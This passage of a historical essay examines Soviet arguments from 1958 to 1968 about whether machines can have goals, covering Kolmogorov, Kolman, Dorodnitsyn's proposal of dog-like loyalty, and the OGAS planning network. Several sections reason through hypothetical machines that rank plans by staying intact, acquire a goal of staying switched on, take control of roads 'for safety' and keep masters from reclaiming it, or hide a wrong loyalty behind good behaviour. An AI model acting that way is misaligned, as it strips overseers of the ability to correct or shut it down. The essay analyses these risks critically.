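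According to Shreyder's *Cybernetics* (1960), an English version of an article from a Soviet medical encyclopaedia, the homeostat passes through a very large number of intermediate states before it finds a stable one, and it cannot use past experience to shorten the search as animals do. On paper this only makes the search slow, but on a real engine every intermediate state is a trial run, and with some values of *c* the engine races. A designer who could prove that the search would end at the right speed might still wreck the engine before then, because he had not foreseen what the search involved.

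The homeostat at least has a goal that somebody wrote down. Sobolev and Lyapunov also describe computers that American engineers were connecting to blast furnaces. The engineers programmed each computer to run its furnace but left certain values blank. The computer recorded what happened in the furnace and what a skilled crew did about it, worked out the missing values from the record, and after several months ran the furnace without the crew. Sobolev and Lyapunov thought it conceivable that a machine that had followed several crews would find better methods than any it could learn from one crew.

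Here people may not choose everything the machine aims at. The crew's conduct determines the missing values, but no one in the crew chose them as targets, and perhaps no one even knew what they were. If a crew always hurried the last charge before the end of a shift, the program could copy that habit along with the crew's skill, and by then the men who might have recognised it would have gone.

Sobolev and Lyapunov described machines as aids to the human intellect and drew no alarming conclusion. But they refused to divide mental work into what a machine can do and what only people can do. They compared human thought to an infinite line and a machine's abilities to a segment of it. A segment can be made long enough to include any given point, but no segment includes the whole line. They did not apply the comparison to goals. If it holds for goals, engineers could give any particular decision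 about what to aim at to some machine, though no machine could make all such decisions.

### A machine that prefers to stay intact

The philosopher M. N. Andryushchenko put the general claim most bluntly, writing in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences) in 1959 that a machine has "no aim, no needs, and no criteria". Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, replied that this was true of the machines of the day, which more or less followed a rigid program that people had written, but that this proved nothing about later machines. Their piece and her answer to it had appeared side by side in Russian in 1960.

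They started from an accepted Soviet definition, by which a person has an aim when he pictures the result of an action before he acts. They then described a hypothetical machine. People write a general algorithm for it and store some criteria in it. It receives information about the world through artificial sense organs and has access to mankind's accumulated knowledge in a machine language. It uses all this to construct many possible programs of action, selects the best by the stored criteria and carries it out. They suggested that selecting the program could count as setting a goal, and carrying it out as realising the goal.

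They gave the preservation of the machine's own structure as an example of a criterion. They meant to show that a machine with aims was compatible with dialectical materialism, and they did not discuss danger. But a machine that ranks programs by how well they keep it intact will give a low rank to any program that lets people dismantle it. People would have chosen that criterion, perhaps without thinking about dismantling the machine.

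Andryushchenko answered that people settle in advance how a machine reacts. A cybernetic toy goes round an obstacle, but its maker could just as well have made it run into the obstacle repeatedly. An animal avoids the obstacle because collisions hurt it. In her view, needs come from the exchange of matter with the environment that keeps an organism alive, and an organism deprived of it soon dies. She contrasted this with imaginary machines in a popular book of 1959 by L. Teplov. These machines roll towards the sun when their batteries run low and into the shade when the batteries are full. Such a machine only stops if it is shut away from the sun, and works again when it is recharged, while a computer is safest when it is isolated and idle.

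This difference is real, and it explains why nobody should expect a computer to fear being switched off as an animal fears suffocation. But it does not rule out the hypothetical machine, which needs only a criterion and a way of comparing programs, not hunger or fear. Andryushchenko also conceded, in discussing machines with an element of chance, that by sorting variants according to assigned criteria a machine "can find a variant not foreseen by the designer". She therefore held that people choose a machine's criteria, but accepted that they may not foresee the results.

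### Kolmogorov on aims without a designer

In his Moscow University lecture of 6 April 1961, "Automata and Life", Kolmogorov raised a question that the argument about designers does not address. After refusing to settle the matter by defining "machine" narrowly, he turned to purposes. Many people defined cybernetics as the science of control systems and held that the first property of all such systems was having a purpose. Kolmogorov told his audience to give up the view that cybernetics deals only with systems whose aims somebody fixed beforehand.

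He said that this view works as long as the organised systems in question resemble us, but fails when one asks how such systems came into existence. Cybernetics then has to explain how ordinary cause and effect, working through natural development, can produce a system that one may regard as acting purposefully. The Army translators wrote "rationally", but "purposefully" better suits his explanation of the term as the ability to protect oneself from harmful influences or to assist in one's own reproduction. He gave crystals as an intermediate case. A crystal seed grows when it is put into a non-crystalline medium, yet a crystal has no distinguishable organs. He thought that such borderline forms were bound to exist.

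Kolmogorov's main example was heredity. Biologists say that the purpose of the mechanism of inheritance is to reproduce a form and pass on its properties, together with a capacity to vary. Kolmogorov asked who sets this purpose, and who "except for the system itself" gives the system as a whole the aim of developing by eliminating unsuitable copies and multiplying the better ones. He concluded that one of the main tasks of cybernetics was to explain how purposeful systems arise, whatever they are made of. Anyone who imitates life with automata must also take into account that aims change during evolution.

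His argument can be tried on the editors' own "fantastic" case of machines that copy themselves. Imagine machines that smelt ore, deliver most of the metal to people and use the rest to build copies. Each one builds one copy a year, so their number doubles annually. A slip in copying then produces a machine that delivers less metal and builds two copies a year, so that its line triples. If the altered machines start at one in a thousand, their ratio to the ordinary ones after *n* years is

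*Rₙ = (1/1000) × (3/2)ⁿ*.

After 17 years there are almost as many altered machines as ordinary ones, and after 18 years there are more. From then on, most of the machines are directed mainly towards making machines. People caused this, since they built the first machine and gave it the power to copy itself, but nobody chose the new aim or wrote it into an instruction. Each further slip of this kind can move the aim further without anyone deciding on it.

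The example makes the strong assumptions that machines copy themselves without supervision, that their copies vary, and that later copies inherit the variations. Engineers could check every copy against the original and scrap any that differed, and nobody in 1961 could build such machines. Still, the example shows that the editors were too confident in extending their claim to self-reproducing machines. People would be the cause of such machines' goals, but they may not have chosen or foreseen them.

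Kolmogorov did not have to retract his 1958 sentence, because it described the machines that existed. In 1961 he still thought cybernetics had achieved less than popular books claimed. The lecture was about what could come about, but Kolman answered it with a statement about existing machines.

### Kolman's reply and the golem

Kolman also objected that equating people with machines overlooks history. People are a product of natural evolution, machines are a product of human social labour, and the time scales cannot be compared. He argued that automata, however advanced, will remain part of technology, the artificial medium that society places between itself and nature. They perform only physical actions, which only people can interpret as ideas. Whatever "free run" people allow a machine, they will always "stand near the cradle".

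Kolman seems not to have noticed that the argument from history supports Kolmogorov's point. If natural evolution produced people, and people have purposes, then purposes can arise without a designer. Kolman would also have to show that this cannot happen among things people have made. The difference in time scales does not show this, because selection works by generations, and the smelting machines went through 18 generations in 18 years. The danger also does not depend on interpretation, because a person downstream drowns whether or not anybody has interpreted the opening of the sluice.

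Kolman's argument is stronger when he insists on evidence. He knew of no machine that set itself problems from outside its program, and he was entitled to ask Kolmogorov's followers for one. But he did not claim to have proved such a machine impossible. He accepted that if science one day described will and emotion formally, nothing fundamental would prevent a device from reproducing them. He called this assumption far from reality but did not dispute that it was legitimate. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that people could build a machine without choosing its goals, just as parents cause a child to exist without choosing what it will want.

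Later in the same essay Kolman retells a legend that Wiener had used in a lecture. A rabbi in the time of the Emperor Rudolf II made a clay servant, a golem, to chop wood and carry water, and brought it to life by putting a note with a name of God in its mouth. One day he went out and forgot to remove the note. The golem chopped up his furniture, flooded his rooms and then threatened the whole region, until the rabbi destroyed it. Kolman uses the story to introduce an argument about capitalism, but it counts against his argument about purposes. The rabbi made the golem and chose both of its tasks, yet he did not foresee how it would carry them out in his absence. If he had also given it some loyalty, as Dorodnitsyn wanted engineers to do with any machine that had a will, it might not have done this damage.

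## The reply that loyalty to people can be built into a machine with a will

Dorodnitsyn made his case for loyal machines in "Machines of the Future", a five-page essay in the 1968 collection by Berg and colleagues. Berg and Kolman had not expected a machine with a will of its own. Dorodnitsyn assumed there would be one, and asked what would keep it from becoming an enemy of man. He answered that its makers could prevent this by building in an attachment to people like a dog's.

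Dorodnitsyn came to computing from aerodynamics. According to computer-museum.ru's *Anatoly Alekseevich Dorodnitsyn*, he graduated from an oil institute in 1931, led seismic survey teams, and then worked out how wind flows over hills. He won state prizes in 1946, 1947 and 1951 for aerodynamics and the design of supersonic wings. He ran the Computing Centre from 1955 and also chaired the state commission that decided which new computers went into serial production. At the centre, Pospelov led a group on artificial intelligence, and another group modelled military tactics. Dorodnitsyn's own research was still on fluids. Math-Net.Ru's *Dorodnitsyn, Anatolii Alekseevich* lists a 1968 paper with N. A. Meller on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how viscous fluids flow.

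So he wrote about thinking machines as an outsider, though few people knew more about the country's existing computers. His essay has no note of an earlier printing and cites no research on machine intelligence. It seems to have drawn no direct reply. The Polish scientist K. Fialkowski, whose essay comes next in the book, and Lem, whose essay closes the American edition, wrote on the same question without mentioning him.

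### What Dorodnitsyn concedes

Dorodnitsyn opens with machines rated at 500,000 kilowatts, each of which does the physical work of five million people, at 100 watts per person. He writes that nobody is afraid of their power, and he regards the computer as a similar amplifier of the intellect. The comparison is hasty, since people decide what such a machine's power is used for, but his argument depends little on it.

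He says the computers of his day only count and carry out the simplest logical operations. They have no will and do what people tell them to. He then concedes nearly every point that other Soviet authors had defended. He considers machine perception technically solved, because a designer can fit a machine with acoustic, optical and thermal devices, and some machines already recognised printed letters and sounds. Designers could also link what a machine recognises to particular emotions, have it act accordingly, and give it a will. He concludes that a machine may become a model of man in every respect, and that an artificial brain may be better than ours because technical processes can run faster than biological ones. He therefore considers machines that oppose man possible in principle.

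Dorodnitsyn argues from Marxism that the world is knowable and mental processes have a material basis like everything else, so people can come to understand and reproduce them. But understanding something does not guarantee being able to reproduce it. Meteorologists understood a good deal about cyclones, as Dorodnitsyn knew better than most, and could not make one. Still, his argument is a fair one against anyone who thought that materialism ruled out a thinking machine, including Berg, the first-named editor of the book. Dorodnitsyn also treats speed purely as an advantage, whereas Wiener thought that because of it people might notice a machine's mistake too late.

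Dorodnitsyn's concession that a machine can have a will is smaller than it sounds, because by giving a machine a will he meant writing into its program "a specific goal for the existence of a given machine". Such a machine still has only the goal that a person wrote, so he shared Kolman's premise that people set the goals of machines. Kolman and Pospelov thought this was true whatever engineers did, but Dorodnitsyn thought engineers had to choose the right goal and put it in before running a machine that might turn out cleverer than they are. Of the Soviet replies, his is the closest to what is now called alignment.

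He first gives two reasons for thinking that a hostile machine is possible but not a real prospect. He thinks pessimistic novelists cannot tell abstract possibilities from real ones, which depend on the conditions under which people build machines and on the laws of progress.

### Captain Nemo's workshop and Lebedev's institute

Dorodnitsyn writes that large collectives build machines in real life, whereas in novels the super-machine is the work of a lone genius, such as Captain Nemo, Jules Verne's submarine commander, or the invisible man. His example is the computer designer Lebedev. Everyone admired Lebedev's talent and love of work, but he could have done nothing without his many colleagues and the large institutes that developed the physics and technology behind his computers. Dorodnitsyn says it would hardly be possible to plunge all these people into "collective suicide".

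This is a good answer to one kind of story, because a project that needs thousands of people gives each of them the chance to refuse or to tell others. But it only rules out a plan whose members can see that it will kill them. Large collectives had already built nuclear weapons, and their members did not regard this as suicide. The members of a collective may also not know what they are doing together. In Dneprov's stadium, 1,400 people translated a sentence without knowing it, and a team that divides a large program in the same way could leave something dangerous in it without any member intending harm.

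Dorodnitsyn's concessions weaken the argument further. Lebedev needed his colleagues because in the 1950s and 1960s only people could do their work. If engineers can build brains better than ours, some of those brains will be able to design circuits and write programs. An engineer like Lebedev with a thousand such machines would be in something like Nemo's position, and the safeguard of needing many people would disappear just as the machines became formidable.

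### After the bomb, the power station

He grants that in states divided into antagonistic classes there may be groups, and even governments, that would want to use machines to harm mankind. He argues from the history of technology that humanity would be able to curb them. Armies first used aircraft to kill people, but aircraft now serve peaceful purposes. Rockets also began in war and were later used in meteorology, topography and communications. Nuclear power stations followed the atomic bomb. He concludes that humanity proves "more clever and stronger" than individuals and eventually turns even what somebody created with malicious intent into a peaceful tool.

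All three examples describe the peaceful uses accurately but leave out the dangerous ones. Airliners did not replace bombers, and in 1968 both superpowers were launching satellites while keeping nuclear missiles ready to fire, often using closely related rockets for both. The history shows that people find peaceful uses for dangerous machines, but not that they give up the dangerous uses.

Dorodnitsyn's phrase "in the final analysis" also sets no limit on how long the conversion may take or how much damage may come first. People who survive a dangerous invention can later describe its history as progress. Nobody would be left to list an invention that killed everyone, so a list of inventions that people survived cannot show that they will survive the next one.

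The examples also don't cover machines with a will, the case he set out to discuss. An aircraft has no goal of its own, so a bomber doesn't resist being turned into a transport plane. A machine with a will, even in his limited sense, keeps pursuing the goal in its program, so anyone who wants to convert it has to change that goal first.

He seems to have felt that history was not quite enough, because he adds a hope that computers will not have to "change their profession" and turn from friends into enemies. Soviet computers had in fact started out on weapons work. He also expects that people will create thinking robots only once society has improved considerably, but he gives no reason why engineers would wait for this.

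### Kashtanka

Dorodnitsyn then asks whether machines with an inherent will might become enemies. He says they will not, because man can reliably keep them subordinate by giving them the right structure of purposes from the start. He gives the example of a clever dog, which serves its master conscientiously, loves him even when he beats it, puts his interests before its own and will sacrifice itself for him. He also cites the dog in Anton Chekhov's story "Kashtanka", who left a kind master for a worse one because she had become attached to the worse one first. He writes that this attachment is "placed in his program" and is one of the emotions that engineers can fully reproduce in a machine.

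The argument addresses a real weakness in Wiener's analogy between machines and slaves, who have wishes that a master must suppress. A dog wants to serve its master, and a machine with the same attachment would have no earlier wish to return to. Dorodnitsyn adds that people owe all their properties, good and bad, to the instinct of self-preservation, which natural selection strengthened over billions of years by removing those in whom it was weak. A machine need not go through that history. Much of the fear of domination comes from assuming that anything intelligent will want to survive and prevail as animals do, and he is right that intelligence does not imply those wants.

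But the dog is less clever than its master, while Dorodnitsyn expects a machine whose brain is better than ours. The way people obtained loyal dogs is also a problem for his argument. For thousands of years they bred from the docile animals and got rid of those that bit. This works when a failure means a bitten hand and the breeder is still in charge afterwards. In a 1986 discussion of the future of computer science, paraphrased by computer-museum.ru, Dorodnitsyn said that engineers can calculate a bridge or a locomotive before they build it, whereas biology, medicine and agriculture still proceeded almost by blind experiment. In 1968 he was promising that engineers could build in the loyalty that breeders had obtained by selection. Yet he offered no calculation, and he expected future machines to differ from current computers far more than those differed from the arithmometer, a mechanical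 calculator.

People's feelings about dogs are also more mixed than the essay allows. *Ambiwalentny obraz psa w robotyce* (Kozhevnikova and Karpova, 2021), an article on the image of the dog in robotics, points out that people see the dog as a friend and companion but also associate it with threat, rabies and aggression. Rabies is a useful case for an engineer because the infected dog had the right attachment from the beginning, yet that attachment does not protect its owner once the disease has reached the dog's brain.

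### Whom the machine would serve

Chekhov's story about the dog Kashtanka presents a harder objection than any in the neighbouring essays. Her first owner, a carpenter, drinks and curses her, and his small son torments her. She gets lost in the street, and a circus clown takes her in, feeds her well, renames her and teaches her tricks. During her first performance, the carpenter and his son call her old name from the gallery, and she runs out of the ring to them.

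Nature had programmed Kashtanka to become attached to somebody, but not to the carpenter in particular. He became her master because he was there when she was young. An engineer who copied this trait would choose how a machine acquires a master, but the master would be whoever reached the machine first. Dorodnitsyn wanted "from the very beginning" to mean that the designer decides who the master is, but his own example shows that a designer can do everything he asks without deciding this.

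The clown's position is worse still. He had trained her for weeks, and she answered to the name he gave her and did what he had taught her in the ring. Her older attachment remained, but he had no way of noticing it, because she behaved exactly like his own dog until somebody called from the gallery. Makers who discovered that they had given a machine the wrong loyalty, and tried to train it into a better one, might be misled by good behaviour in the same way.

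It is also unclear who a machine's masters would be. In the English version, Dorodnitsyn uses "man", "humanity" and "the masters" interchangeably. His argument about collectives makes the masters hard to identify, because a computer built by thousands of people in several institutes, for a ministry that will hand it to a factory, has no obvious first master. If the masters are whoever owns the machine, two hostile states can each have a perfectly loyal one, and each machine will protect its own side by attacking the other. If the masters are all of mankind, the machine needs a way to choose between people whose interests conflict, which a dog doesn't need because it prefers its own household.

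### What "preservation of the masters" would require

Dorodnitsyn then turns from the dog to a purpose that he thinks designers can write down. He says they will give machines the "same simple idea" that evolution gave people, but directed towards preserving the masters. He seems not to notice that this differs from attachment, which makes a dog defer to its master, even one who beats it. A machine meant to preserve its master would have a reason to overrule him. If he were drunk and wanted to drive, it would hide the keys, whereas a machine with the dog's attachment would fetch them.

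A small calculation shows how much the simple idea leaves out. Suppose a household machine scores each course of action as

*V = s + wg*,

where *s* is the probability that its master will be alive a week later, *g* is 1 if he gets his way and 0 if the machine stops him, and *w* is a weight that the designer picks. Let *s* be 0.9999 if the machine keeps him at home, 0.999 if he walks up an easy mountain, 0.99 if he drives drunk and 0.97 if he joins a dangerous expedition that he has spent years preparing for.

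With *w* = 0 the machine pursues preservation alone and locks the door on the walker. It lets him walk only if 0.999 + *w* > 0.9999, so *w* must be above 0.0009. It keeps the drunk out of the car only if *w* is below 0.0099. Any value in between handles both cases, but the mountaineer can leave only if *w* is above 0.0299. No single weight stops the drunk and lets the mountaineer go, because people judge the two by whether they have thought about the risk, which the drunk is in no state to do, and not by its size.

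A defender of Dorodnitsyn's purpose could add terms to it for masters who are drunk, children, people who have been given false information, and people who are endangering someone else. This may well be the right approach, but for each term someone must judge when one person may interfere with another, and the purpose is no longer simple. Wiener had asked people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and Dorodnitsyn answered by naming a purpose without checking whether he desired it.

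### The path the machine finds

People will build machines with feedback, he continues, and the feedback will let the machine itself find the path to the main purpose as man has defined it. As in the steam governor, feedback reduces the error *x − x\** without changing the target *x\**. If *x\** is "the masters are alive", better feedback makes the machine better at locking doors to keep them alive. Feedback cannot reveal that the designer left something out of *x\**. To correct the omission, a person has to look at what the machine is doing, object, and prevail.

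He sets no limits on how the machine may pursue its goal. It could not protect anyone while switched off, so staying on would become an instrumental goal. Dorodnitsyn had treated self-preservation as a product of evolution, but this machine would acquire it as a means of serving people. It might also seek control for the same reason. Roads kill many people every year, and a machine able to run them might work out that its masters would be safer if it did, and safer still if they could not take back control. It would then dominate people as Butler predicted, while remaining loyal to them.

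Dorodnitsyn's account of emotion could help him here. He thinks nature gave people emotions so that they could achieve their aims as fast as possible when they lack information or the time to analyse a situation. Loyalty, as an emotion, might therefore guide a machine in cases that no programmer had listed, where a literal order would fail. A golem with some affection for the rabbi might have hesitated over the furniture. But such quick responses are imprecise. A dog may keep an ambulance crew away from its unconscious owner out of the same attachment that Dorodnitsyn praises.

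Dorodnitsyn also hoped for machines with inspiration, which he described from his own experience. A scientist gathers information for months or years until there is enough to solve the problem, then forgets everything around him and works for days in a kind of ecstasy. Dorodnitsyn writes that a programmer can put all of this into a machine, together with "a specific aim and desire". He did not consider whether a machine in that state would remain loyal to people.

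### "If they are normal, human people"

Dorodnitsyn says the creators of machines will build in the attachment "if they are normal, human people". To explain why, he returns to the instinct of self-preservation. In the Army translation, mankind cannot put an end to this instinct, and "while controlling him, it will necessarily save him from machines". The pronouns are unclear, but the sentence probably means that the instinct governs man and so will save him by making him give machines a protective purpose. On this reading, designers will do this because they want to stay alive, and they need no special virtue.

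Wanting to stay alive gives people a motive to keep machines loyal but doesn't show them how, just as wanting to stay solvent didn't show the owner of Wiener's bottle factory how to control his machine. Fialkowski, whose pages follow Dorodnitsyn's, doubted even the motive. He did not believe in a war between people and automata, and he thought that before one could begin, people would have time to conclude that developing the machines further was unsafe, though he added that they might not want to reach that conclusion. He also expected that automata able to improve themselves and set their own problems would be harder to control than a car, and that living with them would become civilisation's "problem No. 1".

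The instinct also protects only those who have it. Dorodnitsyn had already allowed that some groups and states might want to turn machines against mankind. Such people also want to live, so they would give their machines the purpose he recommends, with themselves as the masters. The machines would serve them as Kashtanka served the carpenter, whether or not they deserved it. His reasons for confidence therefore conflict, because large collectives were a safeguard only in that their members could refuse, and a machine with a dog's loyalty does not refuse its master. A government that now needs thousands of willing soldiers and officials to do harm could use machines that are loyal in just the way he proposed.

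## The reply that the danger lies in capitalism and that socialist planning removes it

Dorodnitsyn's loyal machine would serve whatever masters its makers chose, but he never settled who those masters should be. Kolman, whose essay comes earlier in the same 1968 collection by Berg and colleagues, thought the danger depended on who they were. He argued that capitalists used their machines to throw people out of work and prepare for war, and that the same machines would bring people leisure and plenty if society owned them. He applied to computers Marx's argument in *Capital* that workers who smashed machines needed time to learn to attack the way capitalists used them instead.

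### Rebellious technicians

Kolman quotes a lecture in which Wiener told the story of the rabbi's golem and then said that cybernetic devices can reproduce themselves and build improved successors, but that the most complex devices also fail most easily. The people who service them will need far more education than assembly-line workers, and the more educated people are, the less willing they are to submit to somebody else's will. Wiener concluded that society is therefore in serious danger of falling apart, regardless of what the machines do.

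The Army translation of the last step needs correcting. It has Wiener warn of this danger "if the machines do not also revolt against man". He can hardly have meant that a revolt by the machines would make society safer, so the translators probably misread a Russian construction that means "even if the machines do not revolt". They also say Wiener "sharply defended" the defects of American society in his novel *The Tempter*, but Kolman must have written that he exposed them.

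Kolman replies that Wiener, who was no Marxist, did not see that the danger came from capitalism. He blames the danger of "a revolt of man against automation", as the English translation puts it, entirely on capitalism, which he says exploits and dehumanises people. In a communist society, he says, a person will consciously accept collective discipline, and "the will of the collective becomes his will". The translators lost negatives elsewhere in the book and could also have swapped the two sides in this revolt, but the remark about discipline makes sense only if the rebels are people. Kolman thus begins with a golem that runs amok and ends with a promise that technicians will be disciplined. Earlier in the essay he had argued that machines have no purposes of their own, and he does not return to the question of what a society should do with a machine that follows its orders too literally.

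The rest of Kolman's answer is about war. He writes that Wiener realised others planned to use cybernetics in a nuclear rocket war, but could not destroy the golem he had made, by which Kolman means the science itself. Kolman compares Wiener with Einstein, who felt responsible for the atomic bomb, and says that at a congress in Naples in the fall of 1964 Wiener told him of his torment. That date must be wrong, since Wiener died on 18 March 1964, according to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*. The conversation may have taken place earlier, and the feeling Kolman describes fits what Wiener published.

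Kolman concludes that Wiener never fully understood that the social structure, not science, was to blame for the misuse of great discoveries. This is unfair to Wiener, who did blame the social order. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) quotes him denying that capitalist society had any tendency towards balance. He thought control over the means of communication did more than anything else to drive a society out of balance, and he had both superpowers in mind. He wrote that it was no accident that Russia had had its Berias and America its McCarthys, referring to Stalin's police chief and the senator who hunted communists. Wiener disagreed with Kolman's assumption that the Soviet social order was better.

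Kolman had defended cybernetics against critics who called it a pseudoscience, but his answer to Wiener largely repeats their argument. Like them, he blamed capitalism, though he dropped their charges against cybernetics itself. In 1953 "Materialist" had accused bourgeois scholars of blaming technology for wars, unemployment and crises that capitalism caused. The 1954 dictionary entry, which Peters (2012) translates at length in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, condemned cybernetics as an attempt to replace man with a machine "both in industry and in war".

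### Owners and their interests

Kolman leaves most of the steps from common ownership to safe machines unstated. The full argument is that a machine serves whoever owns it, and private owners can gain from things that harm other people, such as dismissals and arms sales. If everybody owns the machines in common, no owner can gain this way, so machines that work to a common plan serve everyone.

This is the best Soviet reply to the fear that machines will make people superfluous. Suppose that ten weavers each make 10 metres of cloth a day, and that a new loom lets one weaver make 100. One weaver can now make as much cloth as all ten did, so a private owner will probably dismiss the other nine, who then have no wages to buy it with. Common owners could keep all ten and let each work a tenth of the time. Wiener feared that the average person would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's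 money to buy", but this is a disaster only for someone who has to live by selling his labour. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed citizens work, and the state did keep open unemployment very low. But somebody still has to share out the cloth, and common ownership doesn't force that person to do it fairly.

The argument is weaker against the danger that a machine will follow its instructions too literally, because such a machine can harm its own owner. Wiener's manufacturer owned the bottle factory that ruined him. If the state had owned it, the unsold bottles would have piled up in a state warehouse. Soviet planners had the same problem without computers. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as they could because the plan measured output in tonnes. No capitalist profited from this, and nobody in the ministry wanted heavy chandeliers, but the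 factories met the target they had been given, as a computer would have done.

In the 1980s the philosopher Ivan Frolov chaired an Academy council on the philosophical and social problems of science. In a newspaper interview, *Человек в век компьютеров* (Man in the Age of Computers), he still complained that the country often put "tonnes and kilometres" first and lost sight of the human being they were meant to serve. He also saw a danger that people would develop a slavish attitude to the machine. He did not claim that socialism removed this danger, and looked to education and culture for a remedy. Frolov was not against computers. He thought that the Soviet Union had fallen behind even some less developed capitalist countries, partly because people had scared it with "quasi-problems" such as social isolation.

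Common ownership also does not give everyone control. Even if every citizen owned an equal share of a power station, a minister could give orders to its engineers and an ordinary citizen could not. If the minister gains from an order that harms the citizen, a conflict between official and society has replaced the one between owner and society. Kolman's argument therefore needs some way for citizens to correct ministers.

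### A society with feedback

His sketch of a scientifically controlled society seems to offer one. Information flows equally well from the "brain" to the "peripheral organs" and back, with as little distortion as possible. Negative feedback, as in the steam governor, corrects the inevitable deviations from balance. No element is idle or overloaded. The subsystems allow for chance and local conditions instead of following a rigid program. Such a society will spend as little as possible on producing and distributing goods, and its members will have the greatest possible use of them.

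No plan can both minimize cost and maximize output, because the cheapest plan produces nothing and the plan that produces the most leaves no one any spare time. A planner can look for the cheapest way to supply a given quantity of goods, or for the most goods from a given amount of work, but someone must first set the quantity or the amount of work. That is a decision about how people should live, and feedback cannot make it. An engineer chose the steam engine's speed *x\**, but Kolman does not say who chooses the state of balance to which his society keeps returning.

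Kolman says the model must follow the principles of Marx's *The Civil War in France* and Lenin's *The State and Revolution*, or it will be a toy. Marx praised the Paris Commune of 1871 because voters elected its officials, paid them workmen's wages and could dismiss them at short notice. Lenin wanted the same rules for all officials. Recall is a feedback channel from the governed to the governors, and a society that had it could remove a controller who picked a bad target. In 1968, Soviet ballots listed one candidate for each seat, and voters could not dismiss the Party leadership, so Kolman's safeguard rests on an institution that his readers did not have. In 1976 he asked for asylum in Sweden and resigned from the Party in an open letter to its leader, Leonid Brezhnev. This does not refute what he wrote in 1968, but it suggests that he no longer saw the Soviet state as the society in his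 sketch.

Information also flowed back to the "brain" less freely than in the sketch. Peters points out that the Party already saw regulating the circulation of information as its responsibility, and that "noise reduction" could be a technical name for censorship. A censor who suppresses a complaint about a factory can say that he is removing distortion. In Peters's account, cybernetics at first promised to reform the Soviet system but ended up restating the Party's old idea of central management in new words.

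Even without censorship, Kolman's picture has a further difficulty, because he wants signals from below to correct the centre but also wants each person's will to be the will of the collective. A technician's objection to a harmful machine is one of those signals, and he will raise it only if he is willing to differ from the people who gave the order. Wiener's educated worker, who dislikes submitting to another's will, is the one most likely to raise it. Dorodnitsyn's trust in large collectives also depended on people who might refuse, so his reassurance conflicts with Kolman's.

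### What OGAS was meant to do

Soviet mathematicians were meanwhile trying to build part of this society. Kitov had the idea of one "big computer" for the economy before Glushkov did, as Flores points out. After losing his post over his letters to Khrushchev, Kitov contributed a chapter to the 1961 volume *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. According to Baltic Worlds, he described the whole Soviet economy there as a complex cybernetic system made up of a huge number of connected control loops. Regional computer centres would collect and process economic data, and a network would join them into a single automated system of control. The Party programme of October 1961 listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and the popular press began to call computers "machines of communism".

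Glushkov took up the plan in Kiev in the early 1960s. OGAS was to connect a national centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres in large cities, and these to some 20,000 local computers or terminals in factories and offices. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic accounts. The president of the Academy, Mstislav Keldysh, advised him to drop this part because it would arouse needless emotion. Whoever ran a network that recorded every wage and purchase would have seen much of each citizen's life, even under common ownership.

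A simple case shows what the computers were to calculate and what they could not. Suppose that an economy produces only steel and coal. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for tools and rails. The planners want 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal left over for other uses. If *s* and *c* are the total tonnes of each, then

*s = 0.1c + 90* and *c = 0.5s + 50*,

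which gives *s* = 100 and *c* = 100. A real economy has many thousands of products and as many equations, and planners with abacuses and adding machines could balance them only roughly. A network that gathered the figures from the factories could solve them far faster, and solve them again whenever a mine flooded.

People, however, set the 90 and the 50. The planners cannot work out from the equations whether the country needs more steel, or whether the steel should go into tractors or tanks. In Glushkov's design, computers would collect data, balance the plan and work out alternatives, while officials would set the main targets and choose among the alternatives. People would thus still set the goals, as Kolman's argument required, but those people would be officials.

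The figure of half a tonne also comes from a person, the director of the steelworks. If he says he needs 0.6 tonnes of coal for each tonne of steel, the plan rises to about 101 tonnes of steel and 111 of coal, and he ends up with about 10 tonnes of coal to spare. Soviet directors had good reason to pad their figures like this, because a hidden reserve protected them when deliveries failed. A faster computer would calculate the plan correctly from his figure, and the unnecessary coal would arrive sooner. Only a network that could check the steelworks' actual stocks against his figure would expose the padding, so he had little reason to welcome one.

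### The officials and the operators

Glushkov's recollections, dictated in hospital shortly before he died in 1982, are an important source on what OGAS was to cost and how it failed, though they take his side. He recalled telling the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that it would cost about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and bring in at least 100 billion, but that it was harder to organise than the space and nuclear programmes together because it affected all of industry, trade and administration. His rivals were economists who wanted to loosen central planning by giving enterprises more say and judging them by profit. They told Kosygin that their reform would cost no more than the paper the decree was printed on, and he tried it in 1965.

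OGAS came before the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a simple computer switched the lights and played music to the hens, which then laid more eggs. He suggested automating all the poultry farms first and leaving the national network for later. The Politburo approved computer systems for separate enterprises and ministries, but not the network that would have joined them. Ministries went on to install many such systems, which often could not exchange data with one another. Glushkov was not an impartial witness, and a finance minister might reasonably have doubted a forecast of five roubles returned for every one spent.

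Baltic Worlds attributes the failure of OGAS mainly to power. Computers that made economic decisions threatened the established hierarchy, and officials at every level resisted them with repeated reviews, revisions and reorganisations. Once the leadership had lost interest in general economic reform, the network no longer had a clear purpose. Ministries had influence because they decided who received scarce goods and knew things that other ministries did not, and OGAS would have put much of that knowledge on the network. Even if officials had kept the right to choose the targets, they could not have checked a plan with thousands of equations by hand. They would have depended on the people who wrote the programs and entered the coefficients, who would have worked for Glushkov or somebody like him. Glushkov recalled a Western newspaper claiming that he wanted to replace the Kremlin's leaders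 with computers, which can't have improved his standing with them.

The officials feared losing control in almost exactly Wiener's sense. They expected a system whose decisions they could no longer follow or correct in time, and they stopped it. Their success shows that people can refuse an automated system before anyone has built it, which is much easier than stopping it afterwards. But it is poor evidence for Kolman, because the officials were protecting their own authority, the public had no part in the decision, and the result may well have been worse management of the economy.

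The quarrel also bears on the claim that common ownership ends conflicts of interest. Glushkov, the economists, the finance ministry and the factory directors all worked for the same owner, yet they disagreed about who should control production because each stood to gain or lose power. A defender of Kolman could say that this was only the first, socialist stage and that communism would bring the harmony he described, but that would mean the country had computers before it had the safeguard.

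### Socialist computers in the arms race

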